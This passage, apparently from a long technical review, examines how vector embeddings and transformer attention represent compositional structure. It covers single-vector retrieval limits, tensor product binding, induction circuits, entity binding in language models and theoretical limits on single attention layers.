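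LIMIT tests how many separate parts a single vector can keep available. A compositional system also needs this capacity, but LIMIT doesn't test binding, because a list of likes has no roles to swap.

### Geometry or learning?

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, that 2k dimensions are enough to return every possible set of up to k documents, however many documents there are. Four dimensions are therefore enough for pairs. This result undercuts the idea that too few dimensions cause these failures.

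The construction places each document on a curve by giving document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query (24, −22, 8, −1) retrieves documents 1 and 3. Its dot product with document t is 9 − (t − 1)²(t − 3)². The subtracted product is zero at t = 1 and t = 3 and positive everywhere else, so those two documents score highest.

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | −55 |

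The same recipe works for any pair among a million documents. But document 2 loses by only one point, and with a million documents some coordinates reach 10²⁴, so a tiny rounding error would spoil the result. Practical systems need the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, called the margin, to be large compared with the lengths of the vectors.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, analyse this requirement. They scale all vectors to length 1 and ask for relevant documents to score at least m and irrelevant ones at most −m. If queries must be able to return every set of k documents out of n, the largest possible m is about 1/(2√k). Weller and colleagues had proved a lower bound on the number of dimensions d:

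d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For sets of 100 out of 50,000 documents and the best margin, 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of 236 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues sharpen this bound, showing that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin of that size. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, which helps explain why vectors of about a thousand numbers can serve huge collections.

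The cubic curve in the experiment therefore describes what one training method found, and better vectors existed. Bangachev and colleagues report that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions than the objective Weller and colleagues used. For the 46 profiles of LIMIT, five dimensions suffice in principle, but gradient descent on free vectors needed 12, and real models with thousands of dimensions still fail.

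*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the models' failures on LIMIT to a mismatch between LIMIT and their training text, and to an effect called drowning. A single vector for a long list mixes all the items, so each item adds noise to the score of every other. In a simplified model with d dimensions and n items per document, the chance that an irrelevant document outscores a relevant one falls roughly as exp(−d/n). If each item keeps its own vector, this chance falls as exp(−d/log n), which is far faster for long lists.

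Researchers disagree on how much extra training helps. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar data and raised the share of relevant profiles that reached its top ten to at most 2.8%. S and colleagues raised it from about 1% to about 40%. The training data probably account for much of the difference, because Weller and colleagues trained on liked items that didn't occur in the test, while S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random into training and test sets.

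Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, most directly separate what the vector geometry allows from what models learn. On 20 datasets, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to compute a good query vector for each query. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly every dataset. Trained models, which had to produce the query vectors from text, rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

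They also prove that such a gap can be very hard to close. In their artificial task, each document has a binary code, and each digit of the right document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one word in the query can therefore make a quite different document the right one. A small network can represent the solution perfectly, but any learner that uses only averages over the training data, as gradient descent does under certain conditions, needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of keywords. The task is contrived, and a method that uses individual examples can solve it with ordinary algebra, but it still shows clearly that training may not find a solution the network can represent.

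### Binding by multiplication

The problem with sums remains. In 1990, Smolensky proposed solving it by multiplying each part, or filler, by a vector for its role before adding. This multiplication is the tensor product, written ⊗. For two vectors, it gives a grid of every product of a number from the first and a number from the second.

John is still (1, 0) and Mary is still (0, 1). The lover role is (1, 0) and the loved role is (0, 1). In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

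| Step | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the lover | John ⊗ lover = [1 0; 0 0] | Mary ⊗ lover = [0 0; 1 0] |
| Bind the loved | Mary ⊗ loved = [0 0; 0 1] | John ⊗ loved = [0 1; 0 0] |
| Add | [1 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 1 0] |
| Multiply by lover | (1, 0), which is John | (0, 1), which is Mary |
| Multiply by loved | (0, 1), which is Mary | (1, 0), which is John |

The two sentences now have different matrices, and multiplying a matrix by a role vector recovers that role's filler, an operation called unbinding. The dot product can also distinguish the sentences. Multiplying corresponding entries of two matrices and adding the products gives 2 if the matrices represent the same sentence and 0 if they represent different ones. The dot product couldn't distinguish them before because the sum had already discarded the difference.

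Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that the roles don't have to be at right angles, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If loved were (1, 1) instead, multiplying "John loves Mary" by lover would return a mix of John and Mary. Multiplying by (1, −1) would return John alone, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with lover and 0 with loved.

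Binding each name to one of two roles, lover or loved, still isn't enough to represent "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally". Adding the matrices for the two clauses gives the same sum as for "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary", because the sum records who loves and who is loved but not who loves whom. Binding each matrix to a vector for its clause before adding them fixes this, and makes the representation a three-dimensional array.

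Each round of binding multiplies the size. GPT-3's embeddings have 12,288 numbers, so binding one to a role vector of 10 numbers gives 122,880, and five rounds give more than 1.2 billion. Binding two full embeddings to each other takes about 151 million. Much of the later work on binding, as Wattenberg and Viégas describe it, consists of tricks for avoiding this growth:

- Matrix binding multiplies each part by a matrix for its role and adds the results, so the total is no longer than one part. If the lover's matrix changes nothing and the loved one's matrix swaps the two coordinates, "John loves Mary" becomes (2, 0) and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 2). Two dimensions are too cramped for every case, though, because "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" both become (1, 1). Longer vectors make such collisions rarer.
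- Circular convolution squeezes the tensor product of two vectors back to the length of one of them, and unbinding then recovers the filler only approximately.
- Binary schemes shuffle the digits of one string of zeros and ones and combine it with another by addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Unbinding is exact when one of the two parts is known, but storing many pairs takes very long strings.
- Pointers and identifiers leave each part in its own vector and add a reference, such as the position of the related word or a tag that related words share.

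Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the vector for John is not literally present in the finished matrix, as the word is in the sentence, so it can't be a constituent in the Classical sense. Unbinding recovers the vector exactly, so the strength of their objection depends largely on whether a constituent must be literally present or only recoverable.

Trained models can come close to this structure without being designed to. Zhang and McCoy fitted a tensor product followed by a linear map to the vectors that several models produced for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The fit explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three text-embedding models, and over 60% for three language models. Linear probes recovered the subject and the object separately with high accuracy, which would not be possible if the vectors were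 just sums of the words. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves and used a single sentence pattern, so the result may not extend to more varied text.

### One vector for each position

A transformer that reads "John loves Mary" doesn't have to compress the sentence into one vector before using it. Its residual stream has a separate vector at every position, and attention heads can select among them. What happens inside a head is closely related to Smolensky's scheme. Leave out the softmax for a moment, and let k₁, k₂ and so on be the keys and v₁, v₂ and so on the values. The head's output for a query q is then

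v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q

The bracket on the right is a tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles, and multiplying it by the query is unbinding. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes attention as a soft form of binding that works best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and most of the head's attention weight is on a few positions. The transformer stores the keys and values as a list and never has to write out the large matrix, so its memory grows with the length of the text rather than with the product of the vector sizes.

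If the key for John is the lover vector and the key for Mary is the loved vector, the query (10, 0) gives John an attention weight of 0.99995 after softmax, so the head unbinds him almost exactly. But a head that gives both positions equal weight returns (0.5, 0.5) for either sentence, so its output, like a bag of words, doesn't show who loves whom. Separate positions make binding possible, but whether a head does it depends on the network's weights.

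Something also has to put the roles into the keys. Position is a good enough guide in "John loves Mary", but "Mary is loved by John" reverses the order, so an earlier layer has to work out who does what. (Trained language models do bind, and *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that they tell stated facts apart by order of mention.)

Using separate vectors can make retrieval much more accurate. Multi-vector search models keep one vector per token and score a document by finding the best-matching document token for each query token and adding up those dot products. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, a multi-vector model retrieved 99.8% of the relevant profiles for new LIMIT queries after training, while a single-vector model that had learned the training queries perfectly retrieved 6.8%. Multi-vector models also store more numbers, and earlier work had left open whether a single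 vector of the same total size could match them. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proves a separation between the two.

An ordinary language model can do better than single-vector search because it reads the query and the documents together and compares them over many layers. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The limits on single-vector search are therefore poor evidence against transformers in general. The embedding models that fail on LIMIT are also transformers, but they fail after their many vectors have been reduced to one.

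### Tensor products inside attention

If ordinary attention only resembles binding, a layer could be designed to bind explicitly. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) introduces such a layer, whose inputs are already tensor product representations. Each object is a sum of roles bound to fillers, such as colour to yellow and shape to triangle. A head attends to objects in which a given role has a given filler, such as those whose colour is yellow. It then unbinds another role, such as shape, from those objects, transforms the result with a learned matrix, and binds it to a new role in the output.

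In their task, the model receives a reference object, a second object and the name of a property, and must return the reference object with that one property copied from the second. Given a green square, a red heart and the instruction "colour", it should return a red square. The objects come from dSprites, a standard collection of simple shapes that vary in size, position and orientation, and the researchers added colours to them.

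One version of the training data had no red squares, another had no squares on the right-hand side, and a third had no large objects on the right-hand side. The tests put the missing combination in the reference object, in the second object, or only in the correct answer. In a harder setting, two properties interacted, so changing one also changed another component that depended on both.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz compared one layer of TPR-Attention with one layer of ordinary attention and a one-layer residual network (a network that adds its output to its input). They used four or eight attention heads and repeated each experiment with five random starting points. To make the comparison fair, they let all three models copy the reference object and change only what was needed. TPR-Attention had a lower error than both baselines on the held-out combinations, including those with interacting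 properties. They report curves of the error measure used in training, not the percentage of correct answers, so it is hard to tell how often any model would have returned the right object.

The experiment also gives the new layer a lot of help. The researchers supplied the properties of each object by hand, already divided into roles and fillers, so the model never had to find the parts in an image or a sentence. The task is to take a filler from one object and put it into another, which is what the layer is built to do. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz acknowledge that they haven't tested raw images, and that the advantage might not hold in models that stack several layers, as ordinary transformers do.

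## How do attention layers combine parts into wholes?

Unlike TPR-Attention, an ordinary transformer doesn't receive its input already divided into roles and fillers. Its heads have to pick out the parts of a text, relate them and combine them, using only dot products, weighted averages and feed-forward networks. Researchers have traced this process head by head in several small models and partly in a few large ones.

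### What a head can match

Before scaling, a head's score for two positions depends on its query matrix W_Q, its key matrix W_K and the vectors x and y at those positions. One can combine the two matrices into a single matrix M:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ M y, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K

The number in row i and column j of M sets how much the i-th coordinate of x and the j-th coordinate of y together add to the score. Training can put large numbers anywhere in M, so a head can learn to match a closing bracket with an opening one, for example.

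The vectors also carry information about position, and M can use that too. Suppose positions 0 to 3 have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), like a clock hand that moves a quarter-turn at each step. A query matrix that turns every vector back by a quarter-turn changes position 2's vector into (0, 1), which is position 1's vector. So position 2 scores 1 with position 1 and 0 with itself and with position 0. After a tenfold increase in the scores, softmax puts almost all the weight on position 1. This head copies from the preceding token, whatever that token is. (The sine and cosine waves of the original transformer are clock hands of this kind, running at many speeds so that positions don't repeat.)

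Shalizi's description of attention as kernel smoothing still holds in one sense, because the head's output is a weighted average. But in ordinary kernel smoothing, a statistician chooses the measure of closeness, and the data points are fixed. In a transformer, training sets the measure, which needn't be symmetric, and earlier layers compute the points. Kernel smoothing describes what one head does with its queries, keys and values, but not how their contents were computed, and much of the combining happens during that computation.

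Attention can also be read as an associative memory, in which one item of a pair retrieves the other. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) use this reading to analyse a trained head in *Assign and Add*. If M is a sum of products u ⊗ v, as in Smolensky's tensor products, then xᵀ M y is large when x and y match one of the stored pairs. The two items in a pair don't have to resemble each other, so this reading handles position and role better than the smoothing one. But a memory only returns what is already in it, so this reading can't explain how a network adds 17 and 19 to get 36.

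### Attention as a programming language

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes transformers by the programs they could run. It introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. RASP represents attention as two operations, "select" and "aggregate". Select compares every query with every key under some condition and produces a grid of true/false entries. For each query, aggregate then averages the values whose keys were marked true.

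Suppose the keys are 0, 1 and 2, the queries are 1, 2 and 3, and each query selects the keys less than it. Query 1 selects one key, query 2 selects two, and query 3 selects all three. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, averaging the selected values gives 10, 15 and 20. Calculations at a single position, such as adding 1 to each result, correspond to the feed-forward network.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) works through a RASP program that reverses "abcde". The program needs two layers with one head each, in a transformer that can attend to both earlier and later positions.

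1. The first head selects every position and averages a row of numbers that is 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere. Every position gets 0.2.
2. The first feed-forward network computes 1 / 0.2 = 5, the length of the text. It then subtracts each position's index and 1, which gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.
3. At each position, the second head selects the position whose index equals that number, and copies its letter. The result is "edcba".

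The selection doesn't depend on what the letters mean, so the program works on any five symbols. The program finds the length by averaging, which critics liken to blurring.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a subset of RASP programs into transformer weights. This proves that a transformer can represent those programs, but does not establish whether training would find the same solution. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to state, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. It was right 99.9% of the time, but they had trained it to imitate their program's attention patterns as well as its answers.

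RASP either selects a position or doesn't, so it leaves out the graded weights of real attention heads. It also can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, which reflects the fixed number of layers in a transformer. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because people can only program what they can spell out.

### One head builds on another

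The simplest case of one attention head using another's output is the induction circuit, which Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2021 and 2022. The circuit requires two attention layers. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit predicts B.

In the nonsense text "zib dov mek zib", a layer-1 head that copies from the preceding token adds a record of that token to each position, in coordinates that the position's own token embedding doesn't use. In layer 2, a head's query matrix selects each position's own token, and its key matrix selects the recorded one. The head therefore compares the last position's token, "zib", with the preceding token recorded at each position.

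| Position | Token | Note added in layer 1 | Score with the query "zib" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zib | none | 0 |
| 2 | dov | after zib | 1 |
| 3 | mek | after dov | 0 |
| 4 | zib | after mek | 0 |

With the scores multiplied by 10, the head puts more than 99.9% of its weight on position 2 and copies "dov", which becomes the model's prediction. A single layer couldn't do this the same way, because the vector at position 2 contains nothing that connects "dov" with "zib" before layer 1.

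The second head still works by similarity, since it matches "zib" with "zib", but it compares a token with stored information about another token's neighbour. The circuit works equally well for words that never occurred in training, and it comes close to a rule with two open slots. The rule is very simple, though, and its output is always something already in the text.

Exoo and colleagues found a version of the circuit that goes further. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, on inputs such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 =, where the answer is 36. Sums wrap round at 59, as hours wrap round on a clock. After training, the network worked as follows:

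1. In layer 1, the position of each assigned number copies the name before it, so 17 gets the label b. The "=" position copies from both terms of the sum, so it holds b and 19.
2. In layer 2, the head at "=" matches b with the label on 17 and copies 17. It also copies 19.
3. The feed-forward network adds the two numbers.

The researchers then checked whether the network used the same adding step for names and plain numbers. The vectors entering the feed-forward network were nearly identical for the same underlying sum, whether it was given as numbers or names. When the researchers isolated the adding part and fed it pairs of numbers directly, it added 99.94% of all possible pairs correctly.

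This reuse let the model handle new combinations. Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c = 1 followed by c + 3 was missing too. The model got 99.4% of the missing sums right. They also kept certain names out of one side of the sum during training, and the model got 99.6% of those cases right. The second result is a small-scale example of what Hadley calls strong systematicity, which means handling a word correctly in a position it never occupied in training.

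The model learned to add plain numbers first, and after about 5,300 training steps it quickly learned to look up names. But until about step 14,500 it failed completely when b stood on the right of a sum, because its layer 1 head gave b too little weight there. A second training run had a similar delay with a different name on the left. So for a long time the network had the parts and the procedure but couldn't use one part in one of its roles. The gap eventually closed with further training, even though the training data included no examples of that case. Exoo and colleagues also found that the model needed to be trained on at least a quarter of the possible sums to generalise to the rest.

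### Keeping track of who has what

Large language models also have to look things up in a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to link Bob to Thailand.

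"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" proposes that the model adds a tag vector, called a binding ID, to the vector for each name and country. If a text links Alice to France and Bob to Thailand, Alice and France get one tag, Bob and Thailand get another, and the model answers by finding the country with the same tag as the person. Summing the whole sentence into one vector would not preserve which name goes with which country, but here each name and country keeps its own position, so the tags stay separate.

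To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then added and subtracted this difference to swap the tags on the two countries without changing the countries. If the model uses the tags to match people to countries, it should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The accuracies below are for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, and they count an answer as correct if it matches the original passage.

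| Change to the model's activity | Accuracy, questions about Alice's place | Accuracy, questions about Bob's place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the tags on the people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Swapping the positions of the two people or the two countries inside the model changed its answers only slightly, so the tags don't simply record a word's position.

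The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, tags estimated from passages about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. Tags from a task with longer attributes (short biographies) gave only 47%. Larger models had cleaner tags. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model tied the parts together differently.

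*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a part of the model's activity that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and changing that part changed the binding. This suggests that the tags encode order, and that the model finds Bob's country from Bob's position as the second entity. This method works well for two or three pairs, which were all that Feng and Steinhardt used.

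Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 clauses such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They ran a model on one list, then replaced its activity at the last position with activity from a run on another list. They designed the pairs of lists so that each way of looking up the answer would produce a different word. A short example has these two lists:

- In the original list, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
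- In the other list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

The model should answer "jam" if the transplanted activity encodes "the second clause", "ale" if it encodes "the clause with Ann", and "pie" if it holds a pointer to the answer itself.

The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 used all three mechanisms. Order determined the answer when the relevant clause was at the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it was in the middle. There the order signal was imprecise and often led to a neighbouring clause, and the other two mechanisms compensated. A formula combining all three matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every clause the same probability.

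The model needs the pointer because its attention heads can't draw on later positions. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't hold any information about tea, so the model can't answer a later question about who loves tea by searching for the clause label "tea" there. It has to store a pointer back to Tim when it reaches "tea". To check that this was a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues transplanted activity for a word that didn't occur in the original list, and the model didn't produce that word. When they did the same transplant one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did produce the word.

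The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. So language models do bind, and removing the right vector breaks the binding in a predictable way. But how well they bind a fact depends on its position in a list. A symbolic program that stores pairs in a table would not have this problem, though people also remember the start and end of a list better than the middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread the clauses out with up to 10,000 tokens of filler, the search by name weakened and the order signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

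### Abstract roles

Binding ties one particular word to another. To apply a rule, a network also needs something like a variable, which stands for whatever word fills it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They gave it two examples of a pattern of randomly chosen words, followed by an unfinished third. In the pattern ABA, for example, "fox lamp fox" and "tin gale tin" might be followed by "rope ink", which the model should complete with "rope". The other pattern was ABB. The model was right 95% of the time. Because the words were random, it couldn't have relied on which words tend to follow each other in its training text.

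Yang and colleagues propose three kinds of attention head, in this order:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. At the second "fox", the match is with the first word. The head copies the position of the matching word within the example and leaves out most of its identity. The result is something like "A".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, do with these symbols what ordinary induction heads do with tokens. From two examples that ended in A, they predict another A.
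3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, match "A" with the first word of the unfinished example and copy "rope".

The symbol abstraction heads use the dot product to test whether two words are the same, and their output represents that relation rather than the words themselves. This is the clearest reply to the complaint that attention is just about similarity.

To test the account, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but played the role of A in one and B in the other. Moving the activity of particular heads between the prompts shifted the model towards the other rule's answer. Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to remove almost all of the heads with small effects in the same layers to have the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from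 the ordinary induction heads (the correlation between the two scores was 0.13).

The symbols were not fully abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the three steps. They suggest this may be why a model's reasoning, like people's, sometimes depends on a problem's content as well as its form. Two patterns of three words are also a very small sample of abstract reasoning.

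### Composing functions without knowing them

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, give reason for more caution about the word "symbolic". They examined the inner workings of a small transformer of the kind Lake and Baroni used in 2023. Each problem defines some symbols as colours, such as A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and shows what a function does through an example, such as "B S D = pink blue pink". The model then has to work out a new expression, such as "A S B". The function S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

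The model had two encoder layers and two decoder layers, trained on 10,000 problems. On 2,000 new ones, with combinations of definitions that hadn't occurred in training, it was right 94% of the time. Tang and colleagues traced its method to a few heads:

1. In the example, pink came from D, which is in third place, and blue came from B, which is in first place. The heads turn "pink blue pink" into the places 3, 1, 3.
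2. In the question, A is in first place and B is in third. Other heads attach "first" to red and "third" to blue.
3. The last heads go through 3, 1, 3 and output the colour attached to each place, giving "blue red blue".

Swapping the place information for A and B inside the model shifted the main output head's attention to the wrong colour, as this account predicts. Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do similar work. A larger model that handled functions of up to five arguments developed the same circuit.

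The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the function from the model's internal activity at every position and layer. The probes did no better than chance, so the network carries out the function without any representation of it that a linear probe could find. It routes colours by position. When the function symbol moved from the middle to the front, so that "A S B" became "S A B", the network's accuracy dropped to chance.

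How much this counts against a symbolic reading depends on what one expects of symbols. A rewriting rule such as "x S y becomes y x y" is clearly symbolic, yet it also moves symbols around without representing what S means. The model had no lasting meaning of S to store, because S meant something new in every problem. The circuit also separates positions from their contents, as binding requires. The failure with "S A B" is stronger evidence against a symbolic reading. Someone who understands that S is a function can usually find it at the front of an expression, given an example in that form, but this model had learned only to treat whatever stands second as the function. It applies one procedure to everything of the same form only if "the same form" means the same order of symbols.

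### How heads choose an operation

So far each head has had a single job. A layer with several heads can also combine their jobs, and *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2024) gives a way to see how. A hypernetwork is a network that sets the weights of another network. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the matrices that heads 1, 2 and so on apply to a vector before they add it to the residual stream, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the weights these heads give to one particular position. The layer then adds this much from the vector x at that position:

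(a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + …) x

The bracket is a single matrix built for this pair of positions. The list (a₁, a₂, …) works as a code that selects an operation. Suppose head 1 copies a vector unchanged and head 2 swaps its two coordinates. If x is (3, 1), the code (1, 0) gives (3, 1), the code (0, 1) gives (1, 3), and the code (0.5, 0.5) gives (2, 2). All pairs of positions share the same matrices, so an operation learned for one pair is available to every other pair.

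*Attention as a Hypernetwork* tests the idea on SRAVEN, a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing figure in a grid. SRAVEN uses lists of numbers in place of figures. Each row of three lists follows a set of rules, such as a steady progression or a sum, and a model predicts every number in the last list. The numbers can also change order from column to column, so the model has to find out which numbers belong together. Some combinations of rules never appeared in training, although the rules themselves did.

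Large enough transformers trained on enough data solved about 80% of the problems that combined rules in new ways. In the later layers, the codes for problems with the same rule clustered together, as one would expect if the code selects the operation. This evidence is only correlational, since the experimenters didn't change a code to see whether the model then applied a different rule.

HYLA, a variant of attention designed to strengthen the effect, adds a non-linear step to the operation that the code selects and normalises the weights across heads instead of across positions. It did better than standard attention on SRAVEN when models were small or data were scarce. In a separate task on fuzzy logic (logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1), it also did better when more combinations were missing from training. But no model in that task could handle new combinations of terms that were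 entirely absent from training, and HYLA did worse than standard attention in a small test on ordinary text.

### Is attention necessary?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether attention accounts for the abstraction in these circuits. They trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, removing features of the transformer one at a time. To measure whether a network represented the rule abstractly, they computed its average activity at the third word for each pattern and added the difference between the two averages to its activity on new problems. Their "flip rate" is how often this switched the network's answer to the one the other rule gives.

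| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| One shared matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Separate feed-forward weights at each position | 100% |
| A small network in place of the dot product | about 90% |
| Feed-forward layers only, without attention | 100% |

The variant with a shared matrix can only produce symmetric scores, and the last network has no queries or keys. Li and Webb found the same on a task that required binding names to attributes, where a standard transformer and a network without attention both had flip rates of 100%.

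The variety of the training data made far more difference. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the flip rate was 0% when the transformer first became accurate, and with 500 or more it was close to 100%. In another test, each word appeared only as A or only as B during training. The models were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. They had learned which words go with which role, and small-vocabulary models trained this way failed when the roles were reversed. Good performance on problems like those in training therefore didn't show that a network had learned the rule.

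Fodor and Pylyshyn would see this as the familiar problem of explanation. If a network without attention develops the same signature on the same data, and a transformer trained on poorer data lacks it, then attention doesn't explain the signature. But the flip rate shows only that a network represents the rule in a form that one can shift, not that it follows the same steps. Li and Webb don't know how the network without attention applies the rule. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule differently from Llama 3, without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads.

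Attention did make learning faster. The transformer reached its best accuracy after about 20,000 training steps, while the network without attention took about 40,000. The problems were only five words long, and the network without attention had room for just 16 tokens, with different weights for each position. An attention head uses the same matrices at every position, so its advantage may be larger in longer texts, where a network without attention would have to learn the same rule separately for each position.

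## What can a fixed number of attention layers not compute?

An induction circuit needs two layers because the head in the second layer uses information that the first layer wrote. Researchers have proved more generally that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps that build on one another. These limits hold for every setting of the weights, so more training can't remove them. But each proof makes assumptions about the size of the model, the precision of its numbers or the length of the text, and how much the limit matters for a real language model depends on those assumptions.

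### Two lookups in one layer

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the profession of each mother, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. The answer requires two hops, from John to his mother, Helen, and from Helen to her profession, doctor. In a single attention layer, each head computes its query at the position of "John" before that position contains Helen's name, so no head can search for her. The layer has to gather information about all the professions at once.

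Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a single attention layer can't gather enough information to answer a question like "What is the profession of John's mother?" when the list of people is long. They imagine that Faye knows everyone's profession, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Xavier has to give the answer. All three know that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

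1. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen, which is all he needs from her.
2. Faye doesn't know that the question leads to Helen, so she has to describe her whole list. With n mothers and n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them apart.
3. If she sends fewer bits, two different lists lead to the same message. With four mothers and four professions there are 256 lists, but a seven-bit message has only 128 forms. The two lists differ for at least one mother, and if she is John's, Xavier can't know the answer.
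4. An attention layer gives Faye a limited number of bits. Each head's output is one sum divided by another, and Faye can work out what her part of the text adds to each sum. If the output has d coordinates and each number takes p bits, her share comes to (d + 1)p bits per head. Xavier can add the shares together and finish the layer's calculation himself.

A layer with H heads that always answered correctly would therefore let Faye get by with H(d + 1)p bits. Since she needs n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes fail whenever

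H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, with 128 coordinates each. At 16 bits per number, one layer could pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of about 14,400 mothers or more. For random lists twice that long, it guarantees errors on at least 18% of questions. The guaranteed error rate never rises above a third, however long the list. Peng and colleagues expect real layers to do worse, because the proof allows any encoding of the lists, while a head can only add up weighted values.

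### Precision and triples

Although the inequality depends on the numerical precision p, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that a layer can't escape the limit by storing numbers with more digits, even infinitely many.

The split VC dimension adapts the VC dimension, a measure from learning theory, to a single function. The VC dimension of a family of yes/no rules is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible pattern of answers. Dividing a function's input in two turns the function into such a family, because one part can serve as the settings of a rule that acts on the other. The split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension that any such division gives.

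In the example, let the list of professions be the settings, the mother be the input, and the output be whether she is a doctor. For every pattern of yes and no answers across the n mothers, some list produces it, so the split VC dimension is at least n. But a single attention layer reduces the list to a few numbers per head. A rule with few adjustable numbers and a short calculation can't produce every pattern on many inputs, no matter how many digits the numbers have.

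The layer's embedding size, number of heads or output network size must therefore grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The theorem does not specify that power, so unlike the bit count, it gives no figure for a particular model.

Two ordinary layers are enough for function composition. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also consider the harder task of marking every pair of researchers who share a co-author, given a table of who has written papers with whom. They know of no solution with any fixed number of ordinary layers.

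Their remedy is Strassen attention, which scores triples of positions where ordinary attention scores pairs. Position i has a vector f, position j a vector g and position k a vector h, and before scaling the score is

score(i, j, k) = fᵢ · gⱼ + gⱼ · hₖ + hₖ · fᵢ

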